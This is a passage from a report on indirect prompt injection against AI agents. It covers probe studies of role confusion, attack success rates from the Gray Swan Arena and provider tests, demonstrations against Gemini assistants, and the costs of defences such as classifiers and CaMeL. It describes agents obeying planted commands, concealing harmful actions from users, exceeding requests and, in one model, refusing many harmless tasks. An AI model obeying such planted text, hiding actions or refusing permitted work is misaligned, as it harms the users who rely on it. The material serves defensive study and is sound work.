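To test this, Ye and colleagues needed to measure which role a model internally assigns to a piece of text. Researchers often do this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from the model's internal state at a given token. Training the probe on real conversations would not work here, because a user's messages both carry the user label and sound like a user's messages, so the probe could learn either the label or the style. Ye and colleagues therefore wrapped each passage of ordinary web text in five different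 labels in turn (system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool). Because the words were identical under all five, the probe could learn only the effect of the label.

They then applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening, processed by the open model gpt-oss-20b. The conversation included passages of the model's own reasoning, and the probe gave each token a probability of being reasoning. These were the averages for the reasoning passages:

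- 85% with the correct labels
- 83% with all labels removed
- 85% with the whole conversation labelled as the user's

The middle figure is odd because the probe had learned only the effect of labels. It suggests that text written in the style of reasoning puts the model into the same internal state as the reasoning label does. The last figure suggests that style prevails when it conflicts with the label. When the whole conversation was under the user label, the probe assigned a probability of only 2% to the reasoning passages having come from the user.

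Because one conversation and one model are weak evidence, Ye and colleagues also tested 200 real conversations on four open models. They put text written by users under the tool label, where a command planted in an email would appear. The probes still classified it as user text with an average probability of 76–88%, depending on the model, and as tool text with at most 20%.

Position matters as well as style. Text near the start of a prompt registered as system text, and this effect weakened steadily further into the prompt. Inserting genuine system labels made no difference. Ye and colleagues suggest this is one reason the later parts of long system prompts have less effect.

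The researchers then connected these measurements to behavior. In 1,000 trials, an agent had to summarize a web page that contained a planted command to upload a private file. Only the text around the command varied. The attack succeeded in 2% of the trials in which the model's internal state represented the command least strongly as user text, and in 70% of those in which it did so most strongly. The internal state was measured before the model generated anything.

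### Whether the confusion causes the obedience

A correlation like this could arise without role confusion if more persuasive wordings also happened to sound like a user. Ye and colleagues partly addressed this possibility in a separate experiment with planted reasoning. They had another model reword the text to keep its argument but remove the target model's characteristic style. The text's average probability of being reasoning fell from 79% to 29%, and the attack's success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

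This is good evidence that style causes obedience, but weaker evidence that it does so through the internal role, because rewording a text can also change a model's response in other ways. Editing the internal state while leaving the text unchanged is a more direct test.

In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave small open models the same command in two settings, once as a request to carry out and once as a note to summarise. They took the difference between the models' average internal states in the two settings, which gave a direction that separates instructions from data. Probes distinguished the two settings very well, even when quotation marks and other formatting suggested the wrong one.

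Editing states along that direction had mixed results. When Qwen-2.5-7B had to choose between a weather tool and a calculator, copying only this component from the other request changed its choice in 82–98% of cases when the edit was made in later layers. But in simulated attacks on an agent using workplace chat, edits along the same direction left the success rate close to its original 34.6%. Edits along a different direction, calculated from earlier successful and failed attacks, lowered the rate to 21.2%.

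The result for the tools is odd because the weather question and the sum were both genuine requests. Their role should have been the same, so copying it from one to the other should have changed little. The direction evidently carries more than role, which makes the success with tools hard to interpret. The failure with attacks does not refute Ye and colleagues, because a direction that mixes role with other things may be a poor tool for changing role. Their probes also measured something different, the effect of role labels, in larger models.

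A similar problem arises when system and user instructions conflict. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, found that a probe could predict with 97% accuracy which of two instructions Llama-3.1-8B would follow. A classifier that used only which rules conflicted and how they were phrased was 80% accurate. Three standard methods of fitting a probe produced quite different directions, though all separated the outcomes well. Adding the direction that separated them best to the model's internal state barely raised the share of replies that followed the system instruction, from 13% to 16%. Adding an average of four other directions raised it to 53%. A probe, including a role probe, can therefore predict behavior accurately without identifying what controls it.

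### Registering an injection and obeying it anyway

Models often obey planted text even though their internal states distinguish it from clean text. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this a knowledge–action gap in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*. They used linear probes on eight open models, from 2 billion to 2.8 trillion weights, to predict whether the latest tool result contained an injection. Given one clean and one injected case at random, each model's best probe scored the injected one higher 93–98% of the time. The probes stayed accurate on attacks that another model had rewritten until they succeeded. These results are evidence against the explanation that models obey planted text because they misjudge its source, which would predict no such difference in their internal states.

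"Knowledge" may be too strong a word. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) reports that probes trained in the usual way can rely on a passage's position, length or formatting, and that they raised false alarms on most harmless cases built to resemble the injected ones. Dong and colleagues tested their probes on attacks, tasks and whole benchmarks left out of training, which rules out many such shortcuts but not one that all the benchmarks share.

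Even if the probes do detect injections, role confusion could still be occurring, because a model's state might reflect both "this tool result contains something suspicious" and "the user wrote this sentence" at once. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) makes a related distinction between the presence of an injection and its success, and warns that a detector of attack wording may reveal nothing about whether the attack controls the reply.

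A model may also obey a command when it isn't confused about where the command came from. Daniel's email did not imitate anyone. The Phi-3 client may have correctly recognized his request for a confirmation as part of an email and granted it because it was polite and easy to grant. Kariyappa and Suh found the same pattern with secret codes, when a model ranked the instructions correctly but did not act on the ranking. Role confusion probably explains a large share of successful injections, especially those that attackers design to cause it, but it is unlikely to explain them all.

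### Newer models and newer training

The four models that Ye and colleagues probed have roughly 20 to 120 billion weights. Outsiders cannot probe closed models such as Claude or GPT, but they can question them. Edelman and colleagues gave models a conversation, picked out a few words and asked whether the message containing them was a tool result. The wrong role was suggested in some conversations by the content, and in others by imitations of the template's markers in random web text that otherwise gave no hint of the role.

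Every model made mistakes, though not the same ones. Misleading content hardly ever fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but imitation markers did. GPT-5.4 was more vulnerable to misleading content. Style is therefore one cue among several, and models differ in how much they rely on it. This qualifies Ye and colleagues' claim that style dominates.

When the misleading cues were combined, the true label sometimes made no measurable difference. In one test with simulated office tasks, Claude Opus 5 carried out 28.6% of a set of dubious requests when they came from the user and 29.7% when they came from a tool result that imitated the user. The older Claude Opus 4.8 distinguished the two somewhat, carrying out 34.8% from the user and 22.0% from the tool result. The test favored the attacker by allowing any text into the tool result without filtering.

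Edelman and colleagues found that two open models attributed part of a tool result to the wrong role when, and only when, that part was a successful injection.

They attribute the mistakes to what training rewards. In ordinary training conversations, the user's messages sound like a user's, appear where a user's messages normally appear, and carry the user label. A model can identify the role correctly by relying on any one of these cues, so training doesn't teach it to prefer the label, the only cue a third party can't imitate. Which cue the model relies on makes a difference only when someone makes the cues conflict.

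Providers now train on many such cases, which changes how models track roles, though not always as intended. Edelman and colleagues built a two-layer model small enough to inspect and trained it in stages that resemble a real model's. After learning to follow conversations, it determined roles from the content of nearby tokens. Further training on attacks with misleading content stopped it from doing this. The model then attended to role words at what appeared to be the start of a message, whether the marker in front of them was genuine or an imitation. The training had made it resistant to the attacks it included but newly vulnerable to others.

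The same thing happened in a full-sized model, Qwen3.5-27B. Before any extra training, both kinds of cue fooled it completely. Training against misleading content worked very well on new examples of such content, but it helped only slightly with a few kinds of imitation marker and not at all with imitations of Qwen's own markers. Training against imitation markers gave no protection against misleading content.

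## How often planted instructions succeed

Training a model against one kind of planted instruction can leave it vulnerable to another, so the firm cannot tell from its provider's training methods how often a stranger's email would take control of its assistant. To find out, someone has to attack the model and count how many attacks succeed. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempted injections that achieve the attacker's goal.

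The success rate depends heavily on the test. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 against up to 200 attack attempts in each of two settings. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded. When the model reasoned at length and operated a graphical interface, the success rate was 17.8% on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th.

### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

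One of the largest public tests is the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a three-week competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with $40,000 in prizes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 participants made 271,588 different attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times (3.2%). Attempts succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). At least one attempt succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 main scenarios, and against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of them.

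There were 41 scenarios, including four from a trial round. In one of them, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, much as the firm's employee did. The participant writes part of a marketing email in the inbox. The attack succeeds if the assistant marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary, so that the user misses the deadline.

To succeed, an attack therefore had to make the model do something harmful and give the user no sign of it in its final reply. Code compared the model's actions with the harmful one, then a language model scored the reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, always including concealment. Every score had to exceed 7. But only 32 scenarios used both checks. Seven used only the code, so an attack could succeed there without being concealed, and two used only the language model.

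Requiring concealment lowers the rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the second judge, which gives the 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, only 23.7% passed the second judge, so it must have taken the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts, four times its published rate. The higher figure is the relevant one for acts that nobody can undo, such as sending a firm's invoices to a stranger, because telling the user afterwards doesn't reverse them.

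Attacks succeeded most often on agents that call tools such as a mail client (4.8%), followed by agents that operate a screen with mouse and keyboard (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%). Not every model followed this order. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 16.2% of the time when it operated a screen and 8.9% of the time when it called tools.

More capable models were not reliably safer. Across the 13 models, the correlation between the attack success rate and the score on a test of graduate-level science was −0.31, which could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the science test, but their attack success rates were 8.5% and 4.8%. Within the Claude family, the larger models resisted better, with attack success rates of 1.3% for Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5.

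### How realistic the attacks were

The participants knew more than an outside attacker usually would. They could read the whole conversation before writing their text, and they knew which action they had to cause and which tools the agent had used. Gray Swan also asked providers to turn off any filters they place around their models. But participants had to succeed in a single turn, without following up on the agent's response.

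Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are within one turn, but this is true only if real attackers are no better than the participants. OpenAI built its own copy of the Arena and used GPT-Red, a model trained to write attacks, to test GPT-5.1. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers.

The rates also reflect how participants divided their time. They could switch freely between scenarios and models, and a few skilled people produced a disproportionate share of the successes. Gray Swan limited the resulting bias by hiding the models' names and varying the default choice, and most models faced between 130 and 160 attackers. Hiding the names also matters because Anthropic, whose model did best, had proposed the competition and commented on its design.

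Participants also decided, after seeing the agent's response, whether to submit each attempt for judging. They submitted only 67,634 attempts, about a quarter of the total, and the rest count as failures. Most of those probably did fail, but someone who tries ten rough drafts before submitting a good one produces a lower success rate than someone who submits their first attempt.

Most of the models ran without the reasoning they can do before answering. In later reruns, 35% of a set of attacks succeeded against Kimi K2 without reasoning, and 30% succeeded with it. One model is not enough to establish a general effect, and Anthropic's later results were mixed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that reasoning lowered the success rate of attacks against the older Opus 4.8 from 17.4% to 7.0% in coding but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in web browsing.

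### From one attempt to many

An attacker can usually try more than once. If every attempt has the same chance p of success, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At Claude Opus 4.5's rate of 0.5%, this gives 39% for 100 attempts and 99% for 1,000.

Real attempts are not independent, because some texts are much better than others. Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of 2,679 successful attacks. At least half of those that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on it again, whereas only about one in 200 would have if success were pure luck. So most texts have almost no chance against the model, while a few succeed more often than not, and an attacker who has found one of those may need only two tries.

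Attack texts that work are also easy to reuse. With only small changes, one template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, and a single participant contributed all 63 versions of it. Gray Swan removed exact copies from the data but not slightly altered ones. This affects the conclusion in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) that more effort from attackers always produced more successes. Successes did accumulate at a fairly steady rate, but some came from participants reusing a text that had already worked.

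Success rates vary as much between scenarios as between texts. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on tasks that involved operating a screen, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. With reasoning switched on, 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, or 0.54%. All 15 were in the same scenario, where about one attempt in 13 succeeded. If the successes had been spread at random, about nine scenarios would have had at least one. The 0.54% average describes neither that scenario nor the other 13, and a firm deploying an assistant can't tell from it which of them its own assistant resembles.

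The same clustering appears in Claude Opus 4.5's results on an earlier Gray Swan test with stronger attacks. The Decoder reports that attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If attempts were independent, the rates for ten and 100 attempts would have been 38% and 99%. Extrapolating from the single-attempt rate as if attempts were independent therefore overstates how often a persistent attacker succeeds, at least when the attacker keeps using the same methods.

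These rates apply only to attacks, and nearly all the inputs an agent reads are harmless. Dziemian warns that a rate of 0.5% is serious because an agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day, but the number of successful attacks also depends on how many of those inputs contain one. Suppose the firm's assistant reads 1,000 emails a day and one in 10,000 contains an attack as good as those in the Arena. It would then receive one attack every ten days and, at 0.5%, obey one about every five and a half years. Across a thousand such firms, an attack would succeed every two days. The figure of one in 10,000 is invented, and the result depends on it entirely.

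### Fixed lists and attackers who adapt

A static test replays a fixed list of attacks, while an adaptive test lets attackers adjust to the model or defence they face. Static tests are inexpensive and repeatable, and they allow fair comparisons between models as long as nobody has trained the models on the list. Their weakness is that they use attacks that worked on older models or defences. Dziemian and colleagues cite work by Nasr and others (2025) in which adaptive attacks got past defences with reported attack success rates of 0%.

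In the Arena's reruns, success rates depended heavily on which model the attacks had originally beaten. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on every other model, while none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, a much weaker model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A list drawn mainly from attacks on weak models therefore makes a strong model look almost immune. About 67 attacks on the full list (2.5%) succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, including at least 22 of the 44 that had beaten it in the competition.

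Providers also receive the attacks that succeeded against their own models, so that they can train on them. A later model's low score on similar attacks may therefore partly reflect this training, as well as general resistance. Scores also stop being informative once models hardly ever fail a test. Anthropic has retired the benchmark it used before the Arena for this reason, and OpenAI has dropped two of its own tests.

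Google researchers tested Gemini with an adaptive attack program. It drafts injections, discards the ones that fail and refines the promising ones, without knowledge of the model's internals. According to SecurityWeek, the program succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 in an email scenario and 53.6% of the time against the newer Gemini 2.5.

### What newer models achieve

All of the models in the first Arena have successors, and several are much harder to attack. Gemini 3 Pro fell for 16% of the attacks in the reruns, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gray Swan held further rounds in the first and second quarters of 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both published results on attacks selected from them. The table gives the estimated chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within 15 attempts:

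| Model | 1,130 attacks, first quarter (Anthropic) | 1,810 attacks, both quarters (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | – |

The second column of results comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The two columns are not directly comparable, since GPT-5.6 Sol has a different figure in each. Claude Opus 5's rate is a tenth of Sol's in the first column, and GPT-6 Astra's is just under a third of Sol's in the second. That suggests Claude Opus 5 is harder to attack than Astra, particularly since OpenAI tested Astra with safeguards on and Anthropic tested its models without extra ones. But the lists, and probably the conditions, differed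 in other ways too. Both tests are also static, and providers tend to do well on static tests.

In OpenAI's own automated tests, instructions hidden in outside content succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.21% of the time against GPT-6 Astra. However, OpenAI used GPT-Red both to train Astra and to test it, so Astra had already been trained against much the same attacker. Even the ranking of models can depend on the attacker. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* lists OpenAI's rates as 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. Luna was the safest of the three in that test but by far the most vulnerable to the Arena attacks.

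OpenAI also tested injections outside email by giving its models a browsing task in an environment with a simulated message board. Posts on the board urged any agent that read them to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed such instructions in 52% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so 52% is not the rate to expect in ordinary use.

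Anthropic supplements the fixed list with three tests that it describes as adaptive. These are the results with reasoning on and without extra safeguards, first as a share of attempts and then as the number of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded:

| Model | Coding | Operating a screen | Web browsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56%, 13 of 40 | 0.54%, 1 of 14 | 3.70%, 11 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03%, 23 of 40 | 7.14%, 7 of 14 | 31.5%, 81 of 129 |
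| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31%, 7 of 40 | 2.25%, 4 of 14 | 0.93%, 9 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45%, 8 of 40 | 0.82%, 4 of 14 | 29.7%, 71 of 129 |

In web browsing, nearly a third of attempts against Claude Mythos 5 succeeded, although the model did very well in the first two columns and on the fixed list. A deployer therefore needs figures for the kind of work its product does. The scenario counts also can't be compared across columns, because attackers had only ten attempts per scenario in browsing and 200 in the other two tests.

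The automated attacker in the coding test, built by Gray Swan, had not adapted to Claude Opus 5. It had learned by attacking earlier models in the same 40 scenarios, and Anthropic then used it against the new ones. An attacker that had adapted to Opus 5 might have succeeded more often. Anthropic points out that the attacker also had advantages that real ones typically lack, since it had practised on the scenarios used in the test and could fail repeatedly without risk.

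Newer models are not always more resistant to injection. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8, it reported that the model was somewhat less robust to injection than Opus 4.7, although safeguards outside the model closed the gap in practice. A firm that upgrades its assistant's model could therefore make the assistant easier to attack. Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, did as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026), but Anthropic adds that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions.

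### A public challenge with no winner

The developer Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to try to make an assistant that resembled the firm's leak secrets from a file. It ran on OpenClaw, software for personal AI agents, and anyone could email it. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) reports that about 6,000 attempts failed. The assistant used Claude Opus 4.6, and its prompt forbade it to follow emailed instructions to reveal credentials, change its own files, run code or send data elsewhere.

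The 6,000 emails came from whoever took an interest, so they were not a random sample of future attacks and may not include any from more skilled attackers. If they were a random sample, the true success rate would be at most about 0.06%, by the interval used earlier for testing prompts. Willison thinks providers' training has made injections much harder. He still advises against deploying any system in which an injection could cause irreversible damage, because the failure of these emails doesn't guarantee that a more sophisticated attempt would fail.

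Claude Opus 4.6 is also the model that followed planted instructions in 78.6% of Anthropic's screen-operating tests by the 200th attempt. The attacker's goal probably explains part of the difference. Irarrázaval's prompt named the forbidden act, and an email asking for passwords is obviously suspicious. The Arena's designers chose harmful actions that resemble the agent's ordinary work, such as marking an email as read. A request for copies of recent invoices falls somewhere in between.

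The failed attacks still cost Irarrázaval about $500 in model usage, and Google suspended the assistant's account because so many emails had arrived.

### Injections in real products

Injections work in products that people use, not only in simulated inboxes. Nassi, Cohen and Yair demonstrated this with Google's Gemini assistants. An attacker sends the victim an email or calendar invitation that contains instructions, which enter the prompt only when the victim asks the assistant about their messages or appointments. In the demonstrations, the assistant could then switch on appliances in the victim's home, start a video call that recorded the victim, or reveal their location through the web browser.

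Nassi and colleagues reported the problem to Google, which deployed countermeasures. They then reassessed the remaining risk as between very low and medium. They confirmed that the products could be exploited but did not report that criminals had used the method.

Attackers can reach more agents through web pages than through email. Anthropic explains that text planted on a public page can affect every agent that reads it, so the attacker does not have to choose a victim or know anything about the agent's owner. Dziemian and colleagues cite the security researcher Johann Rehberger's 2024 and 2025 demonstrations of what was possible against OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator, the coding agent Devin, ChatGPT's long-term memory, and Microsoft Copilot, from which he extracted personal information.

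It is much harder to establish how often anyone has been harmed. Irarrázaval could count attempts because they all arrived in a mailbox he was watching, and he knew which secret to look for. The firm would have to search its logs for an action that looked like ordinary work. An injection that met both of the Arena's criteria would also leave the employee with a normal-looking summary and no reason to report a problem, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that no attack has succeeded.

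## Defences against planted instructions and what they cost

If an injection leaves no trace in the reply, the firm can't detect it there, so it has to stop the injection before the assistant acts. Training a model to rank instructions helps, and the firm can add its own defences. Its software can mark the stranger's text in the prompt, screen that text before the model reads it, check each action the model proposes, or restrict what the assistant can do. The drawbacks of these defences vary widely in size, and some are easy to miss.

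### Markers and warnings in the prompt

The easiest defence is to add more text. The firm's software puts markers around every fetched email, and the firm explains in the developer message that anything between them is information, not a request. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes two published versions. Spotlighting marks or encodes untrusted text so that its origin stands out to the model, and sandwich prompting repeats the user's task after the untrusted text. In both, the whole email still reaches the model, and no software checks what the model does with it.

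In Zverev and colleagues' tests, templates that set the data apart helped GPT-4 far more than they helped smaller open models. The defence depends on how the model has learned to treat markers, so Peters-Gill and colleagues class it among those that give no hard guarantee. The software also does not mark an email that an employee pastes into the chat.

### Classifiers before and after the model

A classifier is a separate program, often another language model, that labels text or actions as acceptable or suspicious. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how Claude Code, a programming agent, uses classifiers to check both the model's input and its output. Auto mode lets the agent work without asking the user to approve each command.

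A classifier scans whatever the agent's tools return, such as files and web pages, before the agent reads it. If the text looks like an attempt to redirect the agent, the software adds a warning to the prompt but still passes the text on. A false alarm therefore loses no data, but when an attack is real, the agent still reads the planted instruction.

Another classifier judges each potentially harmful action before the software carries it out. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations. This keeps planted text away from the classifier and prevents the agent's explanations from influencing its decision. If the firm's assistant had this check, the classifier would receive the employee's question about urgent messages, followed by a proposed email sending invoices to an unknown address. It could block that email without reading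 the stranger's message. But the classifier can't determine where the details of an action came from. If the employee asked for a reply to a supplier, it couldn't check whether the agent had found the address in the supplier's email or made it up.

The output check has two stages. A quick one gives a yes or no and leans towards blocking, and a slower one reasons about whatever the quick one flagged. Anthropic reports these error rates:

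| Test | Quick stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 by Anthropic's staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| dangerous actions missed, out of 52 in which an agent had exceeded a real user's request | 6.6% | 17% |
| dangerous actions missed, out of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower stage removes most false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%, and those cases involved overeager agents, not injections. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user said as permission. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try another way, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry.

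Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of injection attacks that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, with 72 scenarios and ten attempts at each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the checks switched off, so the classifiers had almost nothing to stop. The results for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, are better evidence of what a filter can add. With GPT-5.6 Sol, automatic review cut the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%, or from about 137 attempts in 720 to 42.

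A poorly matched classifier can greatly reduce the amount of ordinary work an agent completes. *CT0* (2026) tested guards on 32 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel work. Without a guard, the agent completed 23 tasks when it wasn't attacked, and 16 of 64 attacks succeeded. One guard model cut successful attacks to 4 but also cut completed tasks to 13. Another cut successful attacks to 2, and the agent still completed 22 tasks. A filter that looked for fixed patterns of text stopped every attack, but the agent completed its task in only 18 of the 64 attacked runs, compared with 42 without the filter. The study used only two fixed attacks, so the filter's perfect score is weak evidence that it would stop new ones.

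### Why approval requests lose their value

Instead of using a classifier, the firm could ask the employee to approve every outgoing email. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) consider this for an email and calendar assistant in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. They expect review to be fairly easy on a desktop computer and much harder through a voice interface. They also warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, and that even an alert reviewer can miss data hidden in an outgoing message.

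Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if only one in a thousand were dangerous. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence. Partway through each tester's programming session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, whereas auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after answering 50 or more requests.

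The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, so these figures probably understate how careful people are at work. Anthropic also had a product to promote. The decline within a session is harder to explain by low stakes, because the testers had just as little to lose at the start.

People do read some requests. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for whole tasks. Plans come up less often than single commands and give users something to disagree with. The firm would therefore do better to ask only about unusual actions, such as the first email to a new outside address, and to use code to decide the rest.

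### Limiting what the assistant can do

Under the security principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access its task requires. A firm's email assistant needs to read mail, but not send it, to answer a question about urgent messages. If the firm's software withholds the sending tool for that question, an instruction planted in an email can't make the assistant send invoices to anyone, even if the model follows it.

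Withholding the email tool is not an option when the employee wants the assistant to send a message. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that an injection can misuse an agent's permission to send email by having it send a plausible message containing confidential data. Checking the recipient's domain would keep that message inside the firm, but it would not stop the assistant from emailing a colleague with a request to approve a payment, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also count among an attacker's likely goals.

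### How CaMeL works

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, which restricts individual actions according to where their contents came from. CaMeL builds on Willison's 2023 dual-LLM pattern, in which one model plans and another reads untrusted text. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains the design with an email task. In a similar task at the firm, the employee might ask the assistant to find an accountant's address in the latest email and send her a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

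1. A privileged model receives the request but none of the mail. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the language Python: fetch the latest email, extract the address, send the reminder to it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the email and stores it as a variable, which the program can refer to by name. The privileged model never receives the contents.
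3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the address. The interpreter accepts only a reply in the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter attaches labels called capabilities to each value. They record where the value came from and who may read it. Because the address came from an email, its label marks it as untrusted.
5. Before sending, the interpreter applies the firm's policy to these labels. If the address belongs to a known recipient, it sends the reminder. If not, it asks the employee or blocks the message.

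An instruction in the email cannot add a step that forwards invoices, because the program was complete before any model read the email. The instruction could still lead the quarantined model to return the wrong address. The labels and policy in steps 4 and 5 add protection against this, which Willison's original design lacked.

The quarantined model's task is easier than the planner's, so it can be smaller and may run on the firm's own computers. The company that provides the planning model would then never receive the mail.

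However, somebody has to write and update the policies. The firm has to maintain a list of trusted recipients and decide whether the external accountants belong on it. According to Willison, Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that this is a burden and that frequent questions tire users. The guarantee also depends on the interpreter labelling values correctly. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal study of such designs, found that CaMeL can fail to label a value as untrusted when untrusted data affected it only indirectly.

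### How many tasks survive

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the drawbacks of using CaMeL when several agents work together. They divided AgentDojo's tools among specialised agents, such as one for email and one for the calendar, with a coordinating agent above them. Protecting each agent separately was not enough, because an agent treats text from another agent as its user's request, which can give untrusted text authority. Their extension, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels and keeps CaMeL's labels attached.

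The table shows the share of 97 harmless tasks that each system completed, and the share of 949 attacks that succeeded without protection:

| Model | Tasks, no protection | Tasks, CaMeL in each agent | Tasks, multi-CaMeL | Successful attacks, no protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% | 36.1% |
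| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% | 24.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% | 2.1% |

With CaMeL in each agent, at most 0.5% of attacks succeeded against any model, and with multi-CaMeL none did. GPT-4.1 became safe but lost about two-thirds of its completed tasks. GPT-5.5 lost 20 tasks out of 84, although no attack had succeeded against it without CaMeL. In these results, the models that most need the protection lose the largest share of their completed tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5 may have resisted only the attacks in the benchmark and could still be vulnerable to adaptive ones. The main argument for accepting these losses is that CaMeL restricts the plan regardless of which attacks the benchmark contains.

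Claude Fable 5 scored low partly because it refused many harmless tasks, perhaps because the setting resembled a security test. On the 45 tasks left after excluding refusals, its score fell only from 91.1% to 84.4%. On a different benchmark about running industrial equipment, multi-CaMeL reduced GPT-5.5's score from 87.5% to 79.5%. All these tests ran without policies on where data may go, so they measure only how much fixing the plan in advance lowers scores. Such policies would block some further actions, possibly including legitimate ones.

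Most of the lost tasks failed because the program was complete before the agent had read anything. Suppose the employee wants a supplier's delivery date, and the supplier's email says it is in an attached file. An ordinary agent would open the file, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already provides for attachments. Programs can also miss problems that a reader would notice. In some runs, an agent could not find data for the requested period and returned data for a nearby one, which the rest of the program used without checking.

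The firm's employees will also make requests that no fixed plan can carry out, such as "do what this email asks". *AgentDyn* (2026) is a benchmark of open-ended tasks in which the agent needs some of the instructions in the surrounding material. Nearly all the defences that had scored almost perfectly on earlier benchmarks did badly on it.

### Other designs for agents

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns for building agents, including the one CaMeL uses. All six require that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text cannot trigger any harmful action.

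| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still affect |
|---|---|---|
| action selector | the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives the results | nothing, since the model does not read it |
| plan, then execute | the model fixes its list of actions before reading any data | the contents of those actions, such as the body of an email |
| map-reduce | a separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | the answer about that one document |
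| dual LLM | a model with tools plans, and a model without tools reads | the text that the reading model returns |
| code, then execute | the model writes a program that calls tools and reading models, as in CaMeL | the values the program handles |
| context minimisation | software removes the user's request from the prompt before the model writes its answer | anything that remains in the prompt |

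Map-reduce suits a task such as finding this month's invoices and sending them to the accounts department. A separate model checks each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. Instructions planted in a file can cause it to be wrongly counted as an invoice, but an attacker could get the same result more simply by sending a fake invoice.

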